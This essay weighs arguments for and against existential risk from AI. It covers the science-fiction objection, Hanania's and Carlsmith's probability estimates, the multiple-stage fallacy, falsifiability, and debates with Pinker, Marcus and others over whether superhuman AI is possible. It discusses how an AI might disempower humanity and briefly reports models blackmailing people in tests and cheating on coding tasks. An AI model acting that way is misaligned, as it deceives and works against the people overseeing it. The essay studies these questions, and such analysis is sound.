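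The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young came closest to testing the science fiction label itself. In an article for Good Authority, they describe a survey of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners call them "killer robots", and defenders accuse the campaigners of scaremongering with ideas from films. Half of the respondents answered questions about science fiction films before giving their views on the weapons, and half answered them afterwards. Neither the reminder of the films nor the phrase "killer robots" made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a great deal of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons than other people, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. Carpenter had concluded from earlier survey questions that people find the weapons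 frightening whatever they are called.

This counts against the theory that films create the public's fear of AI. It also counts against the theory that films cause the public's lack of concern, because the label did not make people take the weapons less seriously either. But opposing a weapon is different from judging how likely a catastrophe is, and campaigners use the phrase "killer robots" to alarm people, whereas a sceptic who says "that's science fiction" wants to reassure them.

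Experiments on whether science fiction makes people read less carefully have had mixed results. *The genre effect* (2017), by Chris Gavaler and Dan Johnson, found that a science fiction setting made people put less effort into drawing inferences from a story, understand it less well and think less of its merit. If listeners treat arguments that sound like science fiction in the same way, they might reject the basic case without having followed it. But Gavaler and Johnson (2020) found no difference in comprehension or perceived merit between a science fiction version of a story and a realistic one, and readers of the science fiction version worked harder to understand its world. Neither study measured how probable people thought a danger was after somebody had called it science fiction. It is quite possible that the label has little effect of its own, and that people use it when they already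 disbelieve something.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, respond to the objection on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It. In *Isn’t this AI stuff just science fiction?* they write that science fiction authors "aren't prophets, but they also aren't anti-prophets", and that fiction can mislead both people who assume it is true and people who assume it is false. They recommend ignoring the fiction and examining the technology, which amounts to setting the likelihood ratio in the calculation above at about 1. The selection argument suggests that the ratio may be somewhat lower for people who know the idea mainly from films, but the advice is close to right, and it applies to people who share Yudkowsky and Soares's view as much as to sceptics.

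Their example is Franklin Roosevelt, who might have dismissed the atomic bomb in 1939 if he had first read about it in an H. G. Wells novel. In fact, Roosevelt took the warning about the bomb seriously enough to set up a committee on uranium, so the example only shows how such a mistake could happen.

Yudkowsky and Soares go on to argue that the future is bound to look strange. The 21st century would have seemed bizarre to people in the 19th, so strangeness is a poor reason to reject a forecast. This is a fair answer to someone who objects only that the idea sounds weird, but it applies equally to every other strange future, including one where people build superhuman machines and keep control of them. They also suggest that anyone who expects a "normal" future must be assuming that machines will never become smarter than people. That is a claim about step 1, and it needs evidence about machines.

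## The argument that too many things would have to go wrong

A long story can be unlikely even when each part of it is believable. The political commentator Richard Hanania bases his case against the pessimists on this fact in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*. He had always found their arguments somewhat compelling but felt they were wrong. His explanation is that the pessimists need every step of their story to hold, so sceptics need to be right about only one.

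Suppose there are ten objections to the basic case, and each has only a 20% chance of being correct. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%. The chance that at least one is correct is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Ten weak objections can thus make a strong case together, and Hanania thinks it's a mistake to judge the sceptics by the average quality of their arguments. He lists eight views that don't sound crazy to him, with probabilities he says he made up. The last column below shows the product of the chances that the objections fail.

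| Objection | Chance that it is correct | Risk left so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra intelligence brings sharply diminishing returns | 25% | 75% |
| Giving AI acceptable goals turns out to be fairly easy | 30% | 53% |
| AI seeks power only if someone programs it to | 25% | 39% |
| AI is benevolent, because reason and morality go together | 10% | 35% |
| AI finds it useful to bargain with people and keep them around | 10% | 32% |
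| AIs check and balance one another | 10% | 29% |
| AI research stagnates indefinitely | 35% | 19% |
| "Intelligence" is a misleading idea, and there are only separate skills | 35% | 12% |

That leaves a 12% chance that humanity ends, a figure Hanania expects would fall further if he could think of more objections. He then assigns a 40% chance that nobody could prevent the disaster and a 40% chance that politics would block any solution. Multiplying 12% by 0.6 twice gives about 4%, his estimate of the chance that AI is an existential risk and people can do something about it.

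The last step doesn't make anyone safer, since a disaster that nobody can prevent still does harm. Hanania estimates the danger at 12%, and the 4% is the part people could act on. He considers even 4% high enough that people should work on the problem, and he is glad that some do. He rejects the view that catastrophe is more likely than not. He also worries that frightened politicians could delay a hugely beneficial technology, as he thinks they did with nuclear power. So his argument lowers the estimate without dismissing the risk, although its title sounds dismissive.

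### Objections that overlap

The multiplication is correct only if the objections are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't make the others more or less likely to fail. Suppose ten friends each have a 20% chance of missing a picnic. If they would miss it for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one will be absent is 89%. If they would all stay home when it rains and come otherwise, the chance is only 20%.

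Objections to AI risk are probably somewhere between these extremes. For example, the world might be equally likely to be forgiving, with each of ten objections having a 35% chance of being correct, or unforgiving, with each having a 5% chance. Each objection still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one is correct drops from 89% to about 69%, so the remaining risk nearly triples, from 11% to 31%.

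Hanania acknowledges that some of his objections overlap. He notes that the third may be part of the second, and that the first and eighth are close. If we keep only the more likely objection in each pair, the risk rises from 12% to 22%. He answers that there are more ways to divide objections than to combine them, so listing every way of giving AI acceptable goals would make the pessimists' case look worse. But dividing an objection shouldn't make it more likely. If there is a 30% chance that some method works, the chances for the separate methods have to combine to 30%, unless listing them reveals a new reason for optimism.

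Each objection would also have to defeat the whole case by itself, and several of Hanania's wouldn't. An AI that reliably follows instructions would follow those of someone who wanted to make a plague, so the second objection doesn't rule out misuse. If AIs keep people around because bargaining with them is useful, people may survive but still lose control of the future. Hanania himself says AIs balancing one another could create dangers. If an objection has a 30% chance of being correct and would remove only half of the danger, it should lower the estimate by 15%, not 30%.

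The result is also sensitive to single entries in the table. Lowering the chance of indefinite stagnation from 35% to 5%, and changing nothing else, gives a risk of 18%.

### The same arithmetic in reverse

One of Hanania's readers pointed out that a pessimist could use the same method. If ten independent routes to disaster each have a 5% chance, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With Hanania's figure of 20% for each, it would be 89%.

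This calculation has the same weakness. If all ten routes depend on the same conditions, such as a reckless race between companies, the total could be as low as 5%. It could also be higher than 40% if avoiding one route makes another more likely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) observes that measures against one bad outcome may have this effect. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted firms makes misuse harder but concentrates power, while spreading access widely does the reverse. If each route ruled out the other nine, their chances would add up to 50%.

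Each side describes part of the same calculation. A catastrophe can happen through any one route, but each route requires several steps, so a full estimate means multiplying the probabilities of the steps in each route and then combining the results. Hanania's list mainly covers the route in which AI pursues its own goals.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the argument for this risk into six premises about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy who was worried about the risk, gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the probabilities together.

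| Premise | Chance, given the earlier ones | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that confer power, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
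| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith asked readers to treat his estimate of about 5% as very tentative. Using low and high probabilities for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also called the figure a lower bound, because a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases, and the calculation did not cover misuse.

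He had doubts in the other direction too. The picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such specific visions were generally wrong. He also noted that the friends and colleagues he talked to most about AI were heavily selected for being worried about it.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He had called the earlier figure unstable, so its doubling in thirteen months is unsurprising, but the change is a reason not to rely on either figure.

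Carlsmith's appendix has a shorter version of the argument with three premises, which he gives chances of 65%, 35% and 20%, again making about 5% overall. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, and got 77%. Both multiply the same three premises, so the fifteenfold gap comes entirely from what the two men believe about AI. They differ most on the third premise, that badly aligned systems in use will disempower humanity. Counting the steps can't settle that disagreement, which is about steps 3 and 4 of the basic case.

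### Forecasting in stages

Soares suspected that even 77% was too low, because he hadn't properly corrected for what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky's example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which comes to about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%, and he later won.

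Yudkowsky identifies three errors in forecasts of this kind. People fail to imagine how different the world must be if the early stages have happened. A candidate who has won the first four contests, for example, is stronger than he looked at the start. People also forget that there may be other ways to reach the same outcome. Finally, they avoid assigning probabilities near 0% or 100%, so a long enough list of stages will make almost anything look impossible.

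Yudkowsky also accused Jeff Kaufman of the fallacy. Kaufman, a programmer, had estimated the odds that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. He replied that he had made each figure conditional on the earlier stages, and that he knew of no other path nearly as likely. He wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. In the discussion that followed, someone quoted a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. Another commenter fairly complained that calling the method a fallacy confuses a useful technique with the mistakes people make when using it. Carlsmith broke his argument into stages and guarded against all three errors, though he admitted that he might not have escaped them.

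Splitting a risk into stages can inflate the estimate as well as shrink it. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, imagines someone who asks whether humanity will survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. Even if they put the chance of survival at 99% each year, the chance of doom over the century comes to 63%.

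Harms was criticising an estimate by a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger gives a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, and a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough. If it doesn't, there is a 70% chance that better methods will. If those fail too, there is a 60% chance that people will see a near miss and shut the systems down, and finally a 20% chance that the AI simply can't defeat humanity. The risk that remains is

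0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

The blogger said that he had made each stage conditional on the failure of the previous ones. Harms replied that saying so is easier than doing it, and that the list leaves out misuse, slow loss of control and dangers nobody has thought of. (The blogger did put misuse at a further 8%.)

Two of the five stages consist of people taking the danger seriously, in one by developing the better methods and in the other by responding to the near miss. Without those two, the blogger's figures give 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 22%. An estimate that is low because people are expected to act is no reason for them not to act. The blogger himself calls 2.6% an insane level of risk and urges readers to work on the problem.

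### Who has to prove what

Hanania also argues, independently of his arithmetic, that the side with the elaborate story has to show that its scenario is plausible. He says we dismiss most science fiction as a forecast without working out where each book goes wrong. This is reasonable as a rule about attention, since nobody has time to refute every imaginable disaster. But plausibility is a low standard, and a sceptic who arrives at 12% has conceded that the pessimists meet it.

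Once someone has given reasons, the burden of proof depends on what people are deciding. Criminal courts put it on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. Drug regulators put it on the manufacturer, who must show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Someone who wants to halt AI development worldwide should therefore bring much stronger evidence than someone who wants more safety tests. A company that wants to release a powerful system may also bear some burden of proof.

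The saying that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence is a rule about likelihood ratios. To raise a belief from one in a million to 10%, the evidence must be about 110,000 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. To raise it from 1% to 10%, a ratio of 11 is enough. The saying is fair when the starting probability is low for a good reason, as it is for a perpetual motion machine, which would violate well-tested physics. People disagree about the starting probability for AI. No machine has taken control from humanity, but people have also never lived alongside machines that outperform them at nearly everything, so a confident forecast that all will be well is also a claim about something unprecedented.

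### Whether anything could count against the risk

Critics often add that nothing could prove the pessimists wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work, critics say, will destroy the world. They ask for a theory that makes predictions about existing systems, rather than a demonstration of a murderous superintelligence. They object that Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour in chatbots as very weak evidence because a chatbot could be playing a role. By that reasoning, they say, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone.

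The objection is sound against anyone who counts bad behaviour as evidence of danger but doesn't count good behaviour as evidence at all. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a test would catch an AI scheming 80% of the time if the danger is real and 40% of the time if it isn't. For someone who starts at 10%, a positive result raises the chance of danger to 18%. A negative result would occur 20% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it isn't, so a pessimist who accepts that increase must also accept that a negative result lowers the chance to about 3.6%.

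But Barnett and colleagues also argue that the evidence contradicts Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AI will have alien drives, and cite cases of models blackmailing people in tests and cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that these vices are human rather than alien, and that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. If they are right, the theory has failed a test, which means it is testable. The charge of untestability would then reduce to a complaint that the theory's defenders reinterpret it after each result, which would be a fault in the defenders and a good reason to ask them for predictions in advance.

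The charge also doesn't apply to every version of the worry. Carlsmith chose the year 2070 partly so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see his claims confirmed or refuted.

A commenter on the Mechanize essay gave the pessimists' main defence, which is that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that when researchers produce it earlier, people dismiss the experiment as contrived. The first claim could be true, but if it is, good behaviour now is weaker evidence about later systems, and the theory is harder to test where it matters most. The second is a legitimate complaint, because sceptics too should say what would change their minds. In *Nathan Robinson's Primary Argument Against AI Risk*, Bentham's Bulldog put that question to Robinson, a writer who had compared the risk to science fiction. Sceptics can't require a past case of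 AI destroying the world, because nobody would be alive to examine it.

### Uncertainty and very small chances

Other sceptics say that the future is too uncertain to argue about. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or of fossil fuels, and that existential risk from AI is a distant possibility like every other future. He concluded that we should go ahead with AI. Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, replied that this amounts to saying that we have no idea what will happen, so it will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching, he argued, people would not be reassured by having no idea what to expect.

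Alexander considers whether Cowen means that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes, and so has a 1% chance. This reasoning fails because the outcomes aren't equally likely, and anyone can make the list longer. Alexander also recalls the start of the Covid pandemic, when doctors said there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so the lack of evidence showed very little.

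He is less convincing when he says that total uncertainty about a statement should mean a probability of 50%. That rule divides the possibilities into two equal parts, which is no better justified than dividing them into a hundred. Uncertainty can't show that the danger is large any more than it can show that AI is safe. *contra hanson on ai risk*, a forum post answering the economist Robin Hanson, includes the complaint that people worried about AI "only appeal to uncertainty", although the doomsday scenario needs several further assumptions. The complaint is justified wherever those assumptions have no independent support. But uncertainty does rule out the extreme confidence needed to dismiss the risk.

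Sceptics have a good counter-reply, based on a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and says that if you refuse, he will use magic to kill a quadrillion people. You think the chance he is telling the truth is one in a trillion. On a simple expected-value calculation, refusing leads to a thousand expected deaths, so you should hand over the wallet. If you lower the probability, he can name a larger number of victims. Almost everyone agrees that you should keep the wallet, though philosophers dispute why. One reason is that with chances this small, you can just as easily imagine that paying him will cause the disaster.

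The comparison to Pascal's mugging is fair when someone who has lost the argument about probability appeals to the stakes instead, saying that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would justify the same policy. It doesn't fit an estimate of 5% or 12% that rests on reasons about AI, just as it wouldn't fit an airline's decision to ground a plane because of a fault with a 1% chance of causing a crash.

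Even a substantial risk doesn't justify every precaution, because a precaution can create a comparable danger. Hanania argues that holding back intelligence could be an existential risk, because a humanity that stays "stupid" may eventually succumb to a superbug or a nuclear war. That argument needs probability estimates to support it, just as the pessimists' does.

### Objections that name a step

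In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, shows how to criticise a long argument without multiplying guessed probabilities. Grace divides the case into three claims: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be very bad for humans, and such systems would then probably make the future very bad. Grace looks for gaps in each claim, describes what the world might look like if each gap matters, and says that some of the gaps can probably be filled.

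One gap concerns the phrase "goal-directed". A system that always does whatever best serves its goal has a reason to control everything that could affect that goal. But a robot might keep a house tidy by following a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway, without ever looking for new ways to make houses tidier. Businesses might prefer systems more like this robot, because a system that relentlessly pursues a goal would be hard to use safely. If the gap matters, AI systems will run companies and direct traffic much as a person would, and will rarely do anything shocking.

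Another gap in the argument for catastrophe is the step from "not perfectly aligned" to "catastrophic". People's values differ, and this usually doesn't end in disaster. Grace compares learning values to learning faces. Leaving out the nose would ruin a portrait, but image generators almost never do that. If AI learns what people care about as well as it learns what they look like, small errors may be harmless. Those worried about catastrophe reply that a system might understand human values well and only pretend to share them. Grace accepts that this would make the gap much easier to fill.

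Readers can use these descriptions to compare an objection with events. In one of them, most demand is for systems that turn an input into an output, like the chatbots and image generators of 2022, and few systems pursue goals in the world. Companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks, so this reason for reassurance has weakened. The point about small errors in values is unresolved.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a newer objection of the same kind. It argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the thesis that power helps with almost any goal, one in which the search for power goes as far as disempowering humanity, and that the leading defences establish only something weaker. If that is right, one route through step 2 loses much of its support, whether or not the other steps hold.

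Someone who disputes a particular premise can also tell when the evidence on it changes. A sceptical *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares in the newsletter Changing Lanes argued that they never show that a capable AI must come to want things. When the reviewer republished it, he added an Anthropic experiment that seemed to count against him. Models were told that a bad grade for a transcript would lead to "punishment" for its author, and they gave good grades about 74% of the time. When good grades led to punishment instead, and the models had no memory of the first round, the share of good grades fell to 3%. The reviewer acknowledged that this result bears directly on the premise he had challenged. Sparing others from punishment is still very different from seeking power, and the models may have been imitating the kindness in human writing.

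## The argument that such machines are impossible or far off

Many people don't expect an AI catastrophe because they reject step 1 of the basic case, that people will build AI that outperforms humans at most tasks that confer power. If step 1 is false, there is no danger of a superhuman AI escaping control, but people could still use weaker systems to make weapons.

People who reject step 1 make at least four claims: machines can't truly think, general intelligence isn't a coherent idea, current methods will stall, and such machines are decades away, so there is no need to worry yet. Each claim needs its own evidence, and some of the best-known sceptics hold one and reject another.

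### Whether machines truly think

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle published the most famous argument that computers don't understand anything. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but has a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to write answers so good that they take him for a native speaker. The man still understands none of it, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program understands nothing either.

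Philosophers still dispute Searle's conclusion, but the risk doesn't depend on it, because in his story the answers are excellent. If the questions were about how to break into a bank's computers, someone could use the answers to steal the bank's money whether or not anyone in the room understood Chinese.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio agrees that AI lacks "true" intelligence if that means human-like intelligence, but calls the point a distraction in a discussion of catastrophe. He argues that the danger depends on what a system can achieve and what goals it has. He also considers consciousness a distraction, since nobody has shown that a machine needs it to be capable or dangerous.

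The claim about understanding matters when someone uses it to predict performance. In the Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that the systems of the day had no real grasp of what makes sense. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in June 2022 that GPT-3, then the leading language model, was "fundamentally a text extrapolator". He noted that it had needed the equivalent of about 10,000 years of continuous speech to learn language, whereas children get pretty good after three years.

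These are good reasons to doubt that GPT-3 works like a human mind. But Pinker separated that scientific question from the engineering one, and noted that a machine can match or exceed a natural system while working differently, as aeroplanes do. A lack of humanlike understanding therefore lowers the risk only if it limits performance.

### Whether general intelligence means anything

Pinker's main objection was that "general intelligence" is "meaningless". His essay appeared with a reply from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, a post on Aaronson's blog. Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball tactic that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose, and it may not work under another league's rules. He concluded that there are as many intelligences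 as there are goals and environments, so engineers will build better and better gadgets but never an all-powerful superintelligence.

The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, reported that people in the field hotly debate whether "artificial general intelligence" means anything coherent. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, noted that two researchers had collected some 70 expert definitions of intelligence, and argued that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts.

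Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, but gave the example of an AI that would say whatever Albert Einstein would say, only a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If someone then added similar copies of other great minds, nearly everyone would call the result superintelligent. Whether anyone can build such a system is an engineering question that a definition won't settle.

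Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", citing Einstein's views on world government. He also argued that speed helps little with a search that grows exponentially. If each added symbol doubles the number of possible theories, for example, a blind search that runs a thousand times faster can cover theories only ten symbols longer, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Science also depends on experiments, which faster thinking does not shorten.

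Aaronson replied that the machine in the thought experiment already had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts, so it would not be searching blindly. He is right, but Pinker's point about experiments still holds. Even an Einstein who worked out general relativity much faster would have had to wait for a solar eclipse to see whether starlight bends around the sun.

The exchange doesn't undermine step 1, which is about tasks that confer power, not general intelligence. People can test AI on each of these tasks without a theory of what the tasks have in common. Pinker compared the general factor that IQ tests measure to horsepower, a meaningful variable that doesn't explain how cars move. But horsepower is still a good guide to which car will win a race.

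His objection does count against a cruder version of the worry, which assumes that a machine brilliant at one thing must be brilliant at everything. If skills are only loosely related, AI could be superhuman at mathematics for decades and remain mediocre at politics. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, argues that skills are closely correlated. Studies of rats, primates and birds have found general factors of ability like the human one. Among AI models, the best translators are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills. Sarah Constantin, whose reply Aaronson discussed on his blog, had already pointed out that Pinker defends the general factor in people.

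The evidence from AI models is weaker than it looks. Each generation gets more data, computing power and training than the last, which alone could improve many separate skills. A better test would be to train a model intensively on one skill and measure how much its untrained skills improve. Even a strong correlation between skills wouldn't mean that AI passes human level at all of them at the same time.

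### Whether current methods will stall

In 2012 Gary Marcus wrote in The New Yorker that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, was "a better ladder", but a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon. In a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, he said that large language models were "not actually the right solution" and that people should stop focusing only on them.

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had collected simple questions that GPT-3 got wrong. In one, somebody puts two trophies on a table and adds another, and the model must say how many there are. Pinker considered whether larger models would stop making such mistakes and wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". Following Marcus and Davis, he argued that the models had no internal picture of the world and that more training text could at best compensate for this.

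The models did stop making these mistakes. According to Alexander, GPT-4 solved the trophies problem easily. In 2023 Pinker noted that the AIs of the day couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that progress would be exponential. Alexander is Pinker's opponent and chose the quotations. Pinker had also hedged his 2022 prediction and admitted that these networks had already proved his intuitions about their abilities wrong. Still, he predicted too little improvement several times.

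Later results are much further from what the sceptics expected. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of the same name, made up of very hard questions from many academic disciplines, and reported a best score of 8%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2% for the company's newest public model. That model used tools, which may explain part of the gap.

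ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of whether models can handle unfamiliar problems, because they have to work out how new puzzle environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, according to two posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

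A sceptic can fairly suspect companies of training their models for famous tests, but not for a problem nobody had solved. In 2022 Aaronson listed original mathematical proofs among the abilities that language models might or might not show by the end of the decade. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge found it by working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and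 several independent programs had checked it.

*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The work took months. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI had released 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Anyone who says that language models can only rearrange what people have already written has to explain these cases.

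A modified version of Marcus's ladder argument could still hold. A panellist at a World Science Festival discussion argued that most of the recent progress has come from the "harness", meaning the loops, rules and code interpreters that engineers put around a language model, and that this is old-fashioned symbolic AI. The ARC-AGI-3 scores lend this some support. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, instead of 70.3%, so the harness can matter a great deal. If the panellist is right, people who thought bigger language models would be enough were wrong, and Marcus deserves some credit.

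But step 1 is about whatever people build, which could combine language models with other methods. Bengio made this point in 2024, when he warned that nobody could rule out that adding some trick to existing methods would be enough. He had in mind combining GPT-4's knowledge with the planning ability of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human.

Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but argues that nobody has a good reason to expect this to happen just below human level. This is a strong reply to someone who is sure that AI will stall, but it isn't evidence that AI will go far beyond people at everything. A forecaster who doesn't know where the ceiling is should give some probability to a low one. Giving a stall a 35% chance, as Hanania did, would still leave most of the risk.

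Pinker also wrote that even if later models avoided the blunders, that would not show that they were approaching general intelligence, "whatever that is". This is consistent with his view that the term is meaningless, but it also means that no test result could count against him on that point. Critics usually accuse the pessimists of holding untestable theories, but the same complaint applies here. A sceptic can avoid it by naming a task that AI won't be able to do.

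### Whether the worrying can wait

People who say that dangerous AI is far off usually add that there is no need to act yet. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a careful version of this argument in 2023, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They accept that extinction by a superintelligent AI is possible, but consider it very unlikely. They argue that the unknowns multiply faster the further ahead people forecast, until planning around the forecast becomes impractical. Since governments can pass only so many laws a year, they think lawmakers should focus on harms that are already here. They compare the risk to that from asteroids, which could also end humanity but receive little funding.

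Even if the danger is far off, that doesn't by itself justify waiting. A family that wants to retire in 30 years has to start saving long before then, because saving enough takes time. The case for waiting depends on how the time left compares with the time needed to prepare. Bengio points out that laws, regulators and treaties take years and often decades to set up, while nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive. Before ChatGPT came out in 2022, he and most other AI researchers thought such abilities were decades away.

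A hypothetical example shows how much uncertainty about the date matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that dangerous AI arrives within 10 years, a 30% chance within 20 and a 50% chance within 30. Suppose also that preparation takes 10 years. If work starts now, there is a 10% chance that dangerous AI arrives before preparation is finished. If work starts in 10 years, that chance triples to 30%, even though this person's best guess is that the danger is 30 years away.

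Richards and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that early preparation may be for the wrong thing. Detailed rules for the AI of 2021 would be of limited use now. This is a good reason to delay measures that depend on how the systems work, but not measures that take a long time and would help with almost any system, such as training inspectors or negotiating with other countries. The asteroid comparison doesn't support doing nothing either, since legislators funded Spaceguard even though no one expected an impact soon.

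People who worry about AI catastrophe also make dated predictions, some of them bold. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quotes *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker noted in November 2026 that 2027, the authors' most likely year when they published, was about six weeks away, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

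If 2027 passes without the predicted events, forecasters should trust that timetable less, but they shouldn't conclude that the danger was imaginary, just as "decades away" doesn't mean "never". Still, pessimists who keep moving the date should expect people to discount their next one, as people eventually discounted Paul Ehrlich's predictions of famine.

### From test scores to power

By late 2026 even some prominent sceptics, most clearly Marcus, had stopped denying that such machines would come. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* that neither Cooper nor his readers need worry about that.

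Marcus doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over, at least not now or soon. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, though he says it "presumably" will eventually. Even a superintelligent machine that wanted to destroy humanity would need some way of doing it. Marcus says he has never seen a worried person work through how it would do this with any sophistication, and complains that they know nothing about how wars work. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares made the best attempt in their book, but he found it unconvincing.

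So Marcus now grants the part of step 1 that people usually expect him to deny. His remaining doubts are about motives (step 2) and whether intelligence is enough to win (which bears on steps 3 and 4), and they are mainly doubts about extinction. In a 2023 interview (Briefly, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*), he described a possible catastrophe in which people use AI to cause mayhem in the markets, the victims blame Russia, and the conflict escalates to nuclear war. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he warned that AI would cost lives and that leaving companies to police themselves was not enough.

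Writers worried about AI often answer the demand for a detailed plan with an analogy from chess. A beginner who plays a grandmaster can be sure of losing without being able to say which moves will beat him. This is a fair reply to someone who insists on the exact method. But in chess both sides start with equal forces, and the better thinker nearly always wins. In a war, the better thinker can lose for lack of fuel, factories or soldiers. Marcus disputes the assumption behind the analogy, that thinking decides the contest.

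The economic evidence gives his doubts some support. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that AI's effects on American productivity and jobs had been small so far. The recent rise in productivity probably came from causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Most of the analysis dates from June 2026, before the autumn's mathematical results, but those results, such as the proof about prime numbers, wouldn't have changed its findings.

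In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres had raised US output by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the accompanying rise in share prices. Spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imports, which don't count toward US output.

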